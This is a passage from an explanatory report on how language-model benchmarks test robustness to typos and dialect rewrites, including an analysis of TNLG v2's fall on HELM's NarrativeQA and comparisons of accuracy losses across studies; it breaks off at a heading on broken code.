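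The catalogue includes edits that other tests leave out. One drops apostrophes, so that "it's" becomes "its". Another swaps commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", and a third stretches words for emphasis, as in "sooo". The catalogue's "realistic typos" edit combines keyboard slips with common misspellings, phonetic errors and missing spaces, a wider range than HELM or MulTypo covers, though Tran didn't test whether people find the results realistic. A shared catalogue would let researchers repeat each other's tests exactly, provided they also agree on settings, because the same edit can affect one word in ten or one in two.

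### Making a dialect version

Dialect versions are harder to produce than typos because a dialect has its own grammar. The simplest method ignores grammar and replaces individual words. HELM does this with a list from *VALUE* that pairs Standard American English words with African American English ones. This method leaves "does" unchanged in "How many hearts does an octopus have?", although a speaker of African American English might well say "do". If none of a question's words are on the list, its dialect version is identical to the original.

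Liang and colleagues wrote that they did not consider these substitutions "a strong simulation of AAE speech". Their software replaced listed words wherever it could, and they expected this to exaggerate any gap between the dialects. That may be right for vocabulary, but leaving out AAE grammar probably makes the test easier, so it's unclear whether HELM overstates or understates the gap.

HELM's software makes the same substitutions in the reference answer. This is sensible when an edit changes "he" to "she" throughout a passage, because the correct answer changes too. But if a model reads a dialect question correctly and answers in Standard American English, its answer may not match the reference, which is now in dialect.

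#### Grammar rules

*VALUE* uses grammatical rules, and its successor, Multi-VALUE, applies such rules to other dialects too. The rules take little compute, can be inspected, and make the same change every time. When Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran Multi-VALUE on 12 benchmarks in *EnDive*, it converted every question into African American English but did much worse with other dialects. It converted only 42.0% of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, into Jamaican English, and only 11.6% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Some conversions also changed very little. In one reasoning test, 80.5% of the questions converted into Chicano English, a variety spoken in Hispanic communities in the United States, were almost the same as the originals.

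If the rules can convert only some of the questions, and those are easier or harder than the rest, comparing the score on them with the score on the full benchmark gives a biased result. The tester then has to compare scores on the converted questions with scores on the originals of those same questions.

Rules can also fail where grammar depends on meaning. In African American English, "He be doing too much" means that he is always doing too much. A rule that turned every "is" into "be" would change a statement about this moment into one about a habit. To apply the feature correctly, software has to infer from context which the writer meant. Gupta and colleagues say rule-based conversion often fails to capture this use of "be".

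#### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can take context into account when rewriting a question in a dialect. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o three example translations for each of five dialects and asked it to rewrite questions in the same way. The examples came from eWAVE, a database in which linguists record the grammar of varieties of English. Native speakers then rated 120 of the rewritten questions from 1 to 7. For African American English, the average was 6.28 for both faithfulness to the original meaning and fluency. No dialect averaged below 6.02 on any rating.

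These high ratings don't rule out errors. People checked only a tiny part of the benchmark, which drew on more than 8,000 questions, each with a version in every dialect. The average rating could also still be above 6 if one in twenty rewrites changed the correct answer. To assess fluency across the whole collection, Gupta and colleagues relied on scores from GPT-4o, which had also written the rewrites.

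They also threw out rewrites too similar to the original, with a BLEU overlap of 0.7 or more on a scale of 0 to 1. This removed 73.6% of the Indian English questions from one logic test. The filter makes the benchmark harder, as they intended, but less representative, because it tends to remove questions with only one or two features of the dialect, and ordinary speakers of Indian English can write that way.

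Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, found direct evidence that models don't write African American English the way its speakers do. They asked three models to write interviews in the voice of African American speakers and compared the results with transcripts of 272 real interviews. They counted seven grammatical features, including "ain't" and negative concord, which uses several negative words for a single negation ("I don't never have no problems").

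| Uses per 10,000 sentences | Real speakers | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| "Be" for habits | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

All three models used negative concord and the habitual "be" much less than real speakers. Two of them overused "ain't", while GPT-4o-mini hardly used it. The models also produced stereotypes. In a sample of the interviews, Dunlap and McCoy found repeated stories of absent fathers, poverty, gangs and escape through basketball.

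The stereotyped stories matter less for test questions, because a model rewriting an existing question has little room to invent details about someone's life. The grammar matters more, because the test will be too easy if the model leaves out common features of a dialect, and may measure the effect of a caricature if it overuses a few well-known ones. The models in this study were small and wrote without example sentences, so GPT-4o with eWAVE examples may do better. Native speakers' ratings don't settle this, because each sentence can sound natural even if the collection has far too many or too few of some features.

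Model-written text may also be unusually easy for models to read. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility for ordinary paraphrases, which barely lowered most models' scores. They suggest that a model rewording a question may make its language more standard or put it in a style that other models handle well. The same could happen when a model rewrites a question in dialect.

#### Speakers and recordings

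Speakers of a dialect can translate the questions. This keeps a model's writing habits out of the text, and a careful translator will notice when a change would alter the answer. Gupta and colleagues cite ReDial as a benchmark with human translations, and note that such datasets usually cover only one dialect. The main reason is presumably the cost of paying translators. Translation also differs from spontaneous writing. Someone who starts from a Standard American English question may keep its structure, or deliberately add dialect features because the task is to write in dialect.

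Recordings show how people speak when they aren't translating. Dunlap and McCoy's study uses interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, whose speakers were born between 1890 and 2005. HELM used the International Corpus of English, which includes conversations, lessons and court proceedings from countries such as India, Jamaica and Singapore. HELM also used tweets, sorted by a statistical estimate of whether the writer was African American.

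But these collections contain few questions with known answers, and no Standard American English version of the same text. HELM therefore used them to measure how well models predict the next piece of text, not whether they answer correctly. A model may predict one group's tweets less well because of dialect, or because the groups tweet about different things. Recordings are more useful for checking whether artificial dialect is realistic, though people may type a question to a chatbot quite differently from how they talk in an interview.

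### Does the altered question still have the same answer?

Small edits can change what a question asks, most obviously when they alter a number. MulTypo therefore doesn't add typos to numbers, whether they are written as digits or as words such as "three". Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. The trade-off is sensible because a model shouldn't lose credit for correctly solving a problem in which a typo changed a number. Romanou and colleagues likewise protect equations and mathematical expressions from typos.

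MulTypo does not protect names in this way. Leaving the "h" out of "When was Ben Johnson born?" turns a question about a Canadian sprinter into one about Ben Jonson, an English playwright. Lower-casing can cause similar confusion by turning "Polish" into "polish" and "US" into "us". Context makes the meaning clear in most sentences, but a short question may have little context.

A typo can also produce another real word. Swapping two letters turns "from" into "form", and MulTypo allows that swap because different hands type the "r" and the "o". Readers usually notice that the word doesn't fit. Hardly anyone would misunderstand one of Tran's examples, "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", but a model changed its answer from wind to snow. The risk is greater when the new word fits. If "now" becomes "not", the sentence may still be grammatical but mean the opposite.

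Romanou and colleagues checked how often edits change a question's meaning, using the four kinds that seemed most likely to do so: typos, merged words, split words and deleted function words such as "of". For each kind, they took 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in all. GPT-5 compared each altered question with the original and judged whether it had lost any information needed to reach the same answer. It found a loss in five questions, so 99.8% kept all crucial information. The five failures involved words that the question's logic depends on. For instance, splitting up "greater than" can obscure a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities unclear.

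The 99.8% figure comes from GPT-5's judgements. Three experts also judged a smaller sample of 35 questions for each edit and benchmark, but Romanou and colleagues don't report how many of these the experts thought kept their meaning. They report only that the experts agreed with each other 89.2% of the time and with GPT-5 94.0% of the time. If GPT-5 found almost no failures in that sample, most of the disagreements must have been over questions where an expert saw a problem and GPT-5 didn't. The experts' failure rate could then be around 6%, thirty times GPT-5's. Most questions would still keep their meaning, but that failure rate would matter when accuracy drops by only a few points.

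GPT-5 and the experts also saw the original question, which makes a garbled word much easier to read. The people who checked Moradi and Samwald's altered texts had the same advantage, but a model taking the test sees only the altered text.

Tran got a much lower figure for a similar group of edits, with Llama-3.3-70B classifying only 74% of word-level edits as keeping the same meaning. An edit can change a text's meaning without changing the answer, so the two results are compatible. Llama compared the meaning of the texts, while GPT-5 checked whether the answer would stay the same. Tran's check also used only six input texts and a different mix of edits, including synonyms, so the exact percentage means little.

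A better check is whether people can still answer the altered question. Wu and colleagues tested this on 210 cases in which at least one older model had answered correctly with the original Wikipedia passage but wrongly with the revised one. People could still answer 86% of them, so most of the models' errors in this sample were genuine failures. Of the 29 that people couldn't answer, 26 were trick questions whose answer isn't in the passage, and people may get those wrong with the original passage too.

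*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) included this kind of check when building its test. GPT-4o wrote the altered texts, including versions in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. In the first stage, annotators judged whether each text was fluent and had the intended change. Annotators from Singapore judged the Singlish versions and rejected 14% of them, even though GPT-4o is a capable model.

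In the second stage, annotators did the task on the altered text without seeing the original answer. Otmakhova and colleagues updated the reference answer if the annotators settled on a different one, and dropped the text from the test if the annotators couldn't decide. This catches changes of meaning that a side-by-side comparison might miss, but it takes several people per question and works best when the task is easy for humans, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

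For maths problems, the researchers themselves compared the versions. They kept the original answer when "How many miles did Lynn run?" became "Lynn run how many miles?", because none of the quantities had changed. They rejected an edit that replaced words with invented ones and turned "blue birds" into "sprat birds", because the problem asked for the total number of blue birds and nobody could tell whether sprat birds are blue.

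## Why did one model's NarrativeQA score fall from 72.6% to 38.9%?

The most plausible explanation is that the altered questions were too long. HELM's typo procedure adds extra spaces between words, which may have left no room in the prompt for the solved examples that show a model how to answer. This is an inference, since Liang and colleagues present the fall as their example of a serious drop but don't give a cause.

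### The test and the model

NarrativeQA asks questions about books and film scripts. HELM gave each model a summary of a story, followed by one randomly chosen question about it. One summary describes Mark Hunter, a high school student in Arizona who runs a pirate radio station from his parents' basement. The question is "Who is Mark Hunter?" People wrote the reference answers in their own words, and one answer is "He is a high school student in Phoenix." HELM scored the replies by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of a reference answer.

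The model was TNLG v2, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which hadn't released it to the public but gave the HELM team access. It had 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than any other model in the evaluation and three times as many as OpenAI's davinci. Unlike the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it had no instruction tuning (extra training in following requests). It was still the second most accurate model across HELM's core tests, and its 72.6% on NarrativeQA was the third-best score.

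### What the 38.9% measures

The 38.9% is worst-case accuracy, which is the average of the model's lower score on each question, whether that score came from the original text or the altered text. The model's average on the altered text alone was therefore at least 38.9%.

The model's average score on the altered text can't have been higher than 66.3%. Its average on the original text was 72.6%, so the alterations could have raised scores by at most 27.4 points on average, and adding that to the worst-case score of 38.9% gives 66.3%. Reaching that limit would have required a perfect score on the altered version of every question where the model had fallen short on the original, which is very unlikely. The average was probably much closer to 38.9%. Even at the limit, the altered text lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points, so gains and losses that cancelled out can't explain the whole fall.

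A small sample doesn't explain the fall either. The test portion of NarrativeQA has 355 stories, and HELM used one question for each. The average drop of 33.7 points therefore has a standard error of at most 2.7 points. The standard error measures how far the average might be off because of which questions HELM picked.

### A contradiction in HELM's results

Later in the same paper, Liang and colleagues discuss robustness and fairness in HELM's nine question-answering tests, which include NarrativeQA. They write that "all models tend to show consistent drops of 5 to 10 points" and report "no observed cases of the most accurate models suffering especially large drops". The one exception they note is the HellaSwag test, where a model lost just over 15 points when they changed dialect, names and gendered words.

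These statements are hard to reconcile with the NarrativeQA result. TNLG v2 was among the most accurate models on that test, and it lost more than twice as much accuracy as the model in the one exception. Both passages appear in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. In their summary for general readers, Bommasani and colleagues also mention large drops for some models and tests, which agrees with the NarrativeQA figure.

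The general statement may describe the usual pattern and leave out an outlier. The two passages could also come from different versions of the results, or 38.9% could be a misprint. The question-answering section also gives 38.9% as the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 when it answered Google search queries from memory. But a paper with hundreds of percentages will repeat some by coincidence, so this is only weak evidence of an error.

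If the usual drop was 5 to 10 points and the 38.9% is correct, a good explanation has to account for the roughly 24 to 29 extra points that TNLG v2 lost.

### Names and copied misspellings

Changes to characters' names probably don't explain the fall, even though stories are full of names and a reader who can't recognise one can't answer questions about that character. HELM takes its misspellings from a list of common errors, which would rarely include the names of fictional characters. It does put names in lower case, so "Mark Hunter" becomes "mark hunter", which are two ordinary words. That might occasionally confuse a model, but to account for a loss of 26 points it would have to ruin the answers to more than a third of the questions the model had been getting right. Lower-casing also affected the other models, which reportedly lost far less.

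Another possibility is that the model's answers were right but contained misspelled words copied from the story's summary. If the summary contains "goverment" and the model repeats it, the word no longer matches "government" in the reference answer. HELM adjusts the reference answers for its dialect edits, but Liang and colleagues don't say that it does so for typos.

The size of this effect has a limit. F1 can be written as

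F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the reference)

On average, fewer than 10% of the words in an altered summary are misspelled. Even if the model copied every word of its answer from that summary, F1 would fall by less than 10%, or at most 7.3 points from 72.6.

Contractions can lower a single answer's score by more. For example, the model might reply "he's a high school student in phoenix" when the reference is "He is a high school student in Phoenix." Ignoring capitals and the article "a", the reply has six words and the reference seven, but they share only five. The reply's F1 is therefore 10/13, or 0.77, even though it is entirely correct. If a quarter of the answers lost this much, the average would fall by about 6 points.

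Copying could therefore explain an ordinary drop of 5 to 10 points, and it may account for much of the drop in other models. It can't explain why TNLG v2 lost so much more, unless TNLG v2 copied far more of its answers from the text.

### Lost examples

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once, and TNLG v2's was 2,047. HELM usually includes five in-context examples but uses fewer when five don't fit. Each NarrativeQA example includes a summary of another story, so the examples use many tokens.

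The typo recipe adds an average of one space to each gap between words, if its three gap widths are equally likely. TNLG v2 used the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) as OpenAI's GPT-2. That tokenizer joins a single space to the word after it, but each further space generally becomes a separate token. The altered summary can therefore contain far more tokens than the original, even though its words are almost the same.

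Suppose a summary and its question have 600 words, at about 1.3 tokens per word. The original takes 780 tokens. Widening the gaps adds about 600 tokens, for a total of 1,380. HELM alters the test question but not the examples, so an example of the same length still takes 780. The number of examples that fit would be:

| Model | Window (tokens) | Examples with original text | Examples with altered text |
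|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-LM v4-s3 | 8,192 | 5 | 5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4,000 | 4 | 3 |
| davinci | 2,048 | 1 | 0 |
| TNLG v2 | 2,047 | 1 | 0 |

On these assumptions, TNLG v2 gets one example with the original question and none with the altered one. If the test summary and the example are equally long, the altered version loses its only example when each has between about 570 and 790 words. Shorter texts leave room for at least one example, and longer ones leave room for none even without typos. Above about 890 words, the altered summary alone doesn't fit in the window, so HELM has to cut it. If the cut comes at the end, it removes the question.

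Losing the last example can lower a model's score sharply. Liang and colleagues varied the number of examples for some of their models and found that all of them improved clearly between zero examples and one, except on a news summarisation test. Some scored 0% without examples. Beyond one, more examples didn't consistently help. This suggests that text-davinci-002 would lose little by going from four examples to three, while TNLG v2 could lose a great deal by going from one to none. The experiment left out TNLG v2 because its responses took too long, so its score without examples is unknown.

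Without an example, a model may give the right answer in the wrong form. Suppose the reference is "a pirate radio station" and the model gives a correct sentence that contains those words and is 15 words long, not counting articles. The two answers share three words, so F1 is 6/18, or 0.33. One solved example would have shown that a short phrase was enough.

Losing the only example for some questions could explain the whole drop of 33.7 points. Suppose the model's score fell by 7.5 points, the middle of the usual range, on questions that kept an example. If it scored zero on questions that lost their only example, those questions would have to make up 40% of the total to produce the whole drop. If it scored 20% on them, they would have to make up 58%.

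Other HELM results show that scores on reading tests can change this much when only the prompt changes. On a test that supplies a Wikipedia passage with each search query, davinci's F1 score was 0.376 with one set of examples and 0.636 with another. On the same test, BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project, fell from about 60% to 8.5% when the HELM team changed the instructions and labels around the question. The questions had no typos in either case.

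In another test, models judged which web passages answered a search query. Cohere's largest model had the biggest drop under the typo recipe, from 33.1 to 25.3 on a 100-point ranking scale, so TNLG v2 must have lost less than 7.8 points. The recipe put extra spaces between words in this test too, so TNLG v2 could evidently cope with them there, though the passages were much shorter than a story summary.

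### The problem with this explanation

The main difficulty with this explanation is that the score of OpenAI's davinci should have dropped sharply too. The table shows that davinci had the same tokenizer as TNLG v2 and a window only one token longer, so it would have lost its examples on almost exactly the same questions. Yet HELM states generally that the drop is usually 5 to 10 points for all models.

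Perhaps davinci's score did collapse, and the general statement is wrong about davinci as well. Or TNLG v2 may have performed much worse without an example. A fault in the service that ran TNLG v2 is also possible. HELM ran into provider-specific faults elsewhere, such as an error in AI21 Labs' service that prevented the team from reporting results for two AI21 models on one test. A fault would explain why only TNLG v2 was affected, but it would have to affect long prompts and not the search test.

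Of these causes, only losing examples or an error in the service or the report could plausibly produce the whole drop. The lost-examples explanation still needs checking against the prompts and replies that HELM published. If it is right, many of the altered prompts should contain no examples, and the replies to them should be longer or in a different form. Copying would produce replies nearly identical to the originals except for misspellings and contractions, while an error might show up as empty or broken replies. The most useful comparison would be davinci's worst-case score on NarrativeQA.

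How users should interpret the 38.9% depends on what caused the drop. People misspell words, but they rarely put three spaces between them throughout a long text. Wu and colleagues object that artificial edits in general poorly match the ways real text changes. If extra spaces pushed out the examples, the test changed the prompt in a way its designers probably didn't intend, and it would be a mistake to cite the drop as evidence that ordinary typos halve a model's accuracy.

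### GPT-J and the questions whose answers changed

HELM's results include an even lower worst-case score, from a test that didn't involve typos. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, scored 55% on BoolQ's yes/no questions, but its worst-case accuracy was 3.6% on BoolQ's contrast sets, whose edits change the right answer.

One BoolQ question is whether there is an air force base in Anchorage. The passage describes Elmendorf Air Force Base in Anchorage, so the answer is yes. A contrast edit might change the question to whether Elmendorf is in Fairbanks, which makes the answer no. Under worst-case scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly.

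A model that always answers yes would get about half the original questions right but score 0% on such pairs. One that flips a coin would get both versions right 25% of the time, and with four edits per question it would get all five versions right only 3% of the time. GPT-J's 55% was already close to chance, and its 3.6% suggests that its answers hardly depended on the content of the questions. TNLG v2, by contrast, answered well until HELM altered the text in ways that should not have changed the answers.

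Every model's score fell significantly on the BoolQ contrast sets, and several models besides GPT-J had very low worst-case scores despite moderate accuracy. Scores fell less on the film reviews, where GLM-130B's drop of about 9 points was among the largest. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested more than 20 models in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* and also found significant gaps on contrast sets, so the weakness wasn't limited to HELM's prompts.

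### What happened to HELM's worst-case scores

HELM release 0.4.0, which came after the original paper, includes newer models and still reports worst-case accuracy on *BoolQ*. AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo, one of the original 30 models, falls from 77.6% to 65.0%, and the company's newer Jurassic-2 Jumbo falls from 82.9% to 72.9%.

NarrativeQA had no contrast sets, so its score covers only edits that keep the answer the same. That column is labelled as covering misspellings, formatting and contrast sets, so its other scores may also include edits that change the answer, which makes them hard to interpret.

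It is unclear whether the newer HELM leaderboards report worst-case accuracy. Stanford CRFM (2025) announced an Arabic leaderboard in the series in December 2025. The list of result files for version 1.0.0 from Stanford NLP (2024) includes NarrativeQA but doesn't show which measures the files contain. It has no separate file for BoolQ or the film reviews, so that version had probably dropped the contrast-set scores.

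## How much accuracy do models lose to typos, and when does the loss become a collapse?

When about one word in ten contains a typo, recent tests mostly find that models lose between 1 and 15 percentage points of accuracy. Most losses of 30 points or more come from much denser typos, from combining several kinds of change, or from edits that damage something besides spelling, such as a number in a maths problem or the code a model has to complete.

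### Typos in one word in ten

The newest model in these tests is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on four benchmarks: BoolQ; PIQA, which asks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work; HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text; and GSM8K, which contains multi-step school maths problems. They replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 10% of the words. Average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With thinking mode on, which makes the model reason at length before answering, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. Swapping two adjacent letters lowered accuracy less, by 5.0 points without thinking and 8.7 with it.

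GPT-5.4 answered only 100 questions per benchmark, so the detailed results are rough. Keyboard noise made it lose about 22 more correct answers out of 400 with thinking on than with thinking off. Thinking made the loss 17 points larger on HellaSwag but 8 points smaller on PIQA, for no obvious reason. A larger test would be needed to establish that thinking makes the model more fragile.

The older GPT-4o lost 8.0 points to keyboard noise. Four open models (which anyone can download) with 7 to 9 billion parameters lost between 11 and 15 points, measured on 1,000 questions per benchmark.

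Studies covering other languages found smaller losses at the same severity. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in 12 languages with their MulTypo typos. The nine instruction-tuned models each lost about 2 to 4 points, averaged over tasks and languages. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on seven kinds of French task and found losses of 0.9 to 4.0 points from slips on a French keyboard. Leaving out apostrophes or accents caused smaller losses.

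Japanese is a harder case because people usually type a word in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. A single wrong key can change the whole word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of typing "hango" for "tango" ("word"), which produces a meaningless mix of characters. The eleven models in the study averaged 60.9% accuracy on clean questions, 56.2% when the typist swapped two keys and 54.2% when the typist hit a wrong one.

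| Test | Models | Drop at about 10% severity |
|---|---|---|
| Four English benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | 9.3 points (14.7 with thinking) |
| Four English benchmarks | GPT-4o | 8.0 points |
| Four English benchmarks | Four open models, 7–9 billion parameters | 11 to 15 points |
| Five tasks in up to 12 languages | Nine open models, 1–13 billion | About 2 to 4 points |
| Seven French tasks | Six open models, 4–32 billion | 0.9 to 4.0 points |
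| Three Japanese benchmarks | Eleven models, 0.5–20 billion | 4.7 points (swapped keys), 6.7 (wrong keys) |

The blog post *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* puts the human typo rate at about 3%. That can't be a share of words, because in the post's 24-word sample text a 4% rate alters three words and a 16% rate alters twelve. A 3% rate would therefore alter roughly one word in ten. If the post's figure is right, tests at 10% severity, which alter one word in ten, are close to human typing, at least for people who don't correct their mistakes.

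The evidence in this section covers GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, several Claude models up to Opus 4.5, and open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Stronger public models have come out since.

### Heavier typos in multiple-choice questions

Romanou and colleagues used much denser typos in Brittlebench, giving each word a 50% chance of getting one. They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, logic, maths and common misconceptions. They changed the words in six ways, one at a time: typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of one to ten spaces inserted after about one character in ten.

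| Model | Clean score | Drop from typos | Drop from inserted spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 |

The paper's headline figure for each model is the drop in accuracy from whichever of the six changes hurt it most: 6.49 points for Opus 4.5, 9.32 for GPT-5 and 9.42 for Llama 3.1 8B. Inserted spaces did the most harm to Opus and Llama 3.1 8B, so those two figures don't measure losses to typos. These spaces can split words, whereas HELM's only widened existing gaps.

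GPT-5's 9.3-point loss may overstate the effect of typos. GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points on each of the six changes, including spaces around punctuation, which lowered Opus's accuracy by 0.2 points. It also lost about 5 points when another model reworded the questions, but less than a point when the researchers kept the wording and put quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the question. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 was trained on these questions and did better on their exact wording. In that case, part of the 9.3-point loss would come from any change in wording, and the typos themselves would account for closer to 6 points. Romanou and colleagues also point out that GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning.

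The differences between models are uncertain too. When Romanou and colleagues recalculated the headline drops on random selections of the six benchmarks, the 95% interval was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The intervals are wide because the loss depends heavily on the benchmark. For example, Opus lost only about 2% on MMLU from typos.

A second analysis in the same paper gives a smaller loss for Opus 4.5. It pools the questions from all six benchmarks, so larger benchmarks count for more, and it leaves out replies from which the software couldn't extract an answer. Counted this way, Opus scored 92.0% on clean questions and 89.2% under typos, deleted function words and inserted spaces taken together, a loss of 2.8 points. The clean score is 13 points higher than in the table, so any single figure for Opus 4.5 needs an explanation of how it was calculated.

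Adding solved examples to the prompt changed the loss from typos by less than 4 points for most of the open models. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which lost 7.5 points without examples and 18.3 with them.

### Why the studies disagree

Severity doesn't explain the differences between these results. Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.6 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where one word in ten had a typo, and 9.3 points in Brittlebench, where half of the words did. The two studies used different benchmarks, which could account for some of this. But Zhu and colleagues also tested this model on GSM8K several times, always at 10% severity, and their own results differ enormously:

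| Experiment | Questions | Clean | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Effect of prompt length | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Repair methods | 100 | 81% | 65% | 67% |
| Changes inside the model | 100 | 80% | 42% | – |

Keyboard noise lowered the model's accuracy by 18, 5, 16 or 38 points, depending on the row, and letter swaps lowered it by 28, 1 or 14. With only 100 questions, chance could shift a drop by about ten points, but it can't explain the gap between the first two rows. Zhu and colleagues compare each of their repair results only with its own baseline, because the experiments used different questions and prompt templates. The same caution should apply to comparisons between studies. The exact prompt or typo-generating program can evidently matter more than the choice of model.

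The loss may depend partly on where the typos fall. Mibayashi and Ohshima altered the question but not the answer options or the instructions. Zhao and colleagues altered the test item but not the instructions. If typos also appear in the instructions or the option labels, a model may know the answer but fail to give it in the form the grader expects.

How a test determines a model's answer matters for the same reason. Yu and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each listed answer and took the most probable one, rather than asking for a written reply, so a model couldn't lose marks for bad formatting. This may partly explain why the French losses are so small. Their method also shows that, for most of the answers that went from right to wrong, the model had assigned almost equal probability to the two best options on the clean question.

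The loss also depends on the language. In Zhao and colleagues' results at 10% severity, the Gemma models' average score rose from 56.4 to 57.5 in English but fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. The Qwen models' average fell from 62.3 to 58.8 in English and from 38.3 to 31.6 in Bengali. On 60 hard competition maths problems, scores again tended to fall more in Bengali and Russian than in English, French or German. In translation, typos in the source text did more harm when models translated into English than when they translated from it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with typos in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet.

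Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on primary-school maths in Chinese fell from 94% to 64% when they replaced characters with others that have nearby numbers in Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers. This drop can't be compared properly with the English results, because people typing Chinese don't make that mistake. A Chinese character also carries much more of the meaning than an English letter does, so replacing one removes more information.

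### How the loss grows with severity

A collapse is clearest in Zhu and colleagues' main test. The table shows the average accuracy of the four smaller open models as keyboard noise affects more of the words.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50 | 86 | 81 | 77 | 67 | 56 |
| PIQA | 50 | 80 | 71 | 63 | 53 | 49 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 62 | 51 | 48 | 38 | 29 |
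| GSM8K | About 0 | 69 | 62 | 56 | 38 | 19 |

On GSM8K, accuracy falls from 61.9% at 5% severity to 19.1% at 30%. At 30%, the models are hardly better than guessing on the other three benchmarks. This is surprising because people can still easily read a text in which three words out of ten have one wrong letter.

Some of the collapse may have occurred because typos disrupted the form of the model's replies, not just their content. Every PIQA question has two options, so random guessing would score about 50%. Mistral-7B scored 45.9% at 20% severity and 45.4% at 30%, and random guesses on 1,000 questions would rarely score that low. More likely, some replies contained no answer that the grader could recognise.

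Other studies used denser typos and found no such collapse. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) put typos in 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in each question and tested twelve open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as the share of words with typos rose, but the largest loss was 10.6%, for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that fell to the level of guessing in Zhu and colleagues' tests, lost about as much as Phi. Together with Brittlebench, this is good evidence that a high share of misspelled words isn't enough to cause a collapse on multiple-choice questions.

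The kind of typo matters more as typos become denser. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of MulTypo with Wikipedia errors and random edits, the small model Gemma 3 4B got these scores on maths problems:

| Severity | MulTypo | Wikipedia errors | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| 70% | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

At 10% severity, the errors from Wikipedia did about as much harm as MulTypo's. At 70%, they did far more, and the model scored less than half as high as it did with MulTypo's. Differences in the kind of typo are therefore fairly safe to ignore when comparing tests with light typos, but not when comparing tests with heavy ones.

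### Does arithmetic suffer most?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable to typos, and Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They are right if the loss is measured in points. As keyboard noise rises from 0 to 30% of words, the four open models lose 50 points on GSM8K's multi-step math problems and 29 on BoolQ's yes/no questions.

But a model can't fall much below 50% on yes/no questions, however badly it reads them. On BoolQ the models started only 36 points above the score from guessing, so they had far less to lose. A fairer comparison divides the loss by the amount that was there to lose:

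share lost = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − score from guessing)

At 10% severity, keyboard noise removes about a fifth of the models' margin over guessing on GSM8K, a quarter on BoolQ, over a third on HellaSwag and more than half on PIQA. Arithmetic suffers least by this measure, and the MulTypo results point the same way. Between 10% and 70% severity, Gemma 3 4B lost 28% of its score on maths problems. It lost 56% of its margin over guessing on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has three possible answers, although Zhao and colleagues describe XNLI as the more robust task. Whether typos hit reasoning hardest therefore depends largely on whether one subtracts the score expected from guessing.

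#### Changed numbers

Letter swaps hurt arithmetic more than keyboard noise does. At 10% severity, the four models averaged 44% on GSM8K with letter swaps and 56% with keyboard noise. One reason is that the swaps could also change numbers. For example, "15" could become "51", and a model that solved the new problem correctly would get no credit.

Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the original problem. The answer became wrong 77% of the time when a swap changed a number, and 33% of the time when it didn't. Changed numbers therefore inflate the loss but don't explain all of it.

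For stronger models, changed numbers may explain most of the loss. On GSM8K without thinking, keyboard noise and swaps lowered accuracy by 4 and 15 points for GPT-5.4, 4 and 18 for GPT-4o, and 1 and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. On each of the other three benchmarks, swaps lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy less than keyboard noise did. This pattern would make sense if strong models can read through most misspelled words but can't recover a changed number. The explanation also requires that keyboard noise mostly spared the digits, and Zhu and colleagues' description of the method leaves open whether it did. MulTypo and the French study both protected numbers, so changed numbers can't explain the losses they measured.

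#### Broken code

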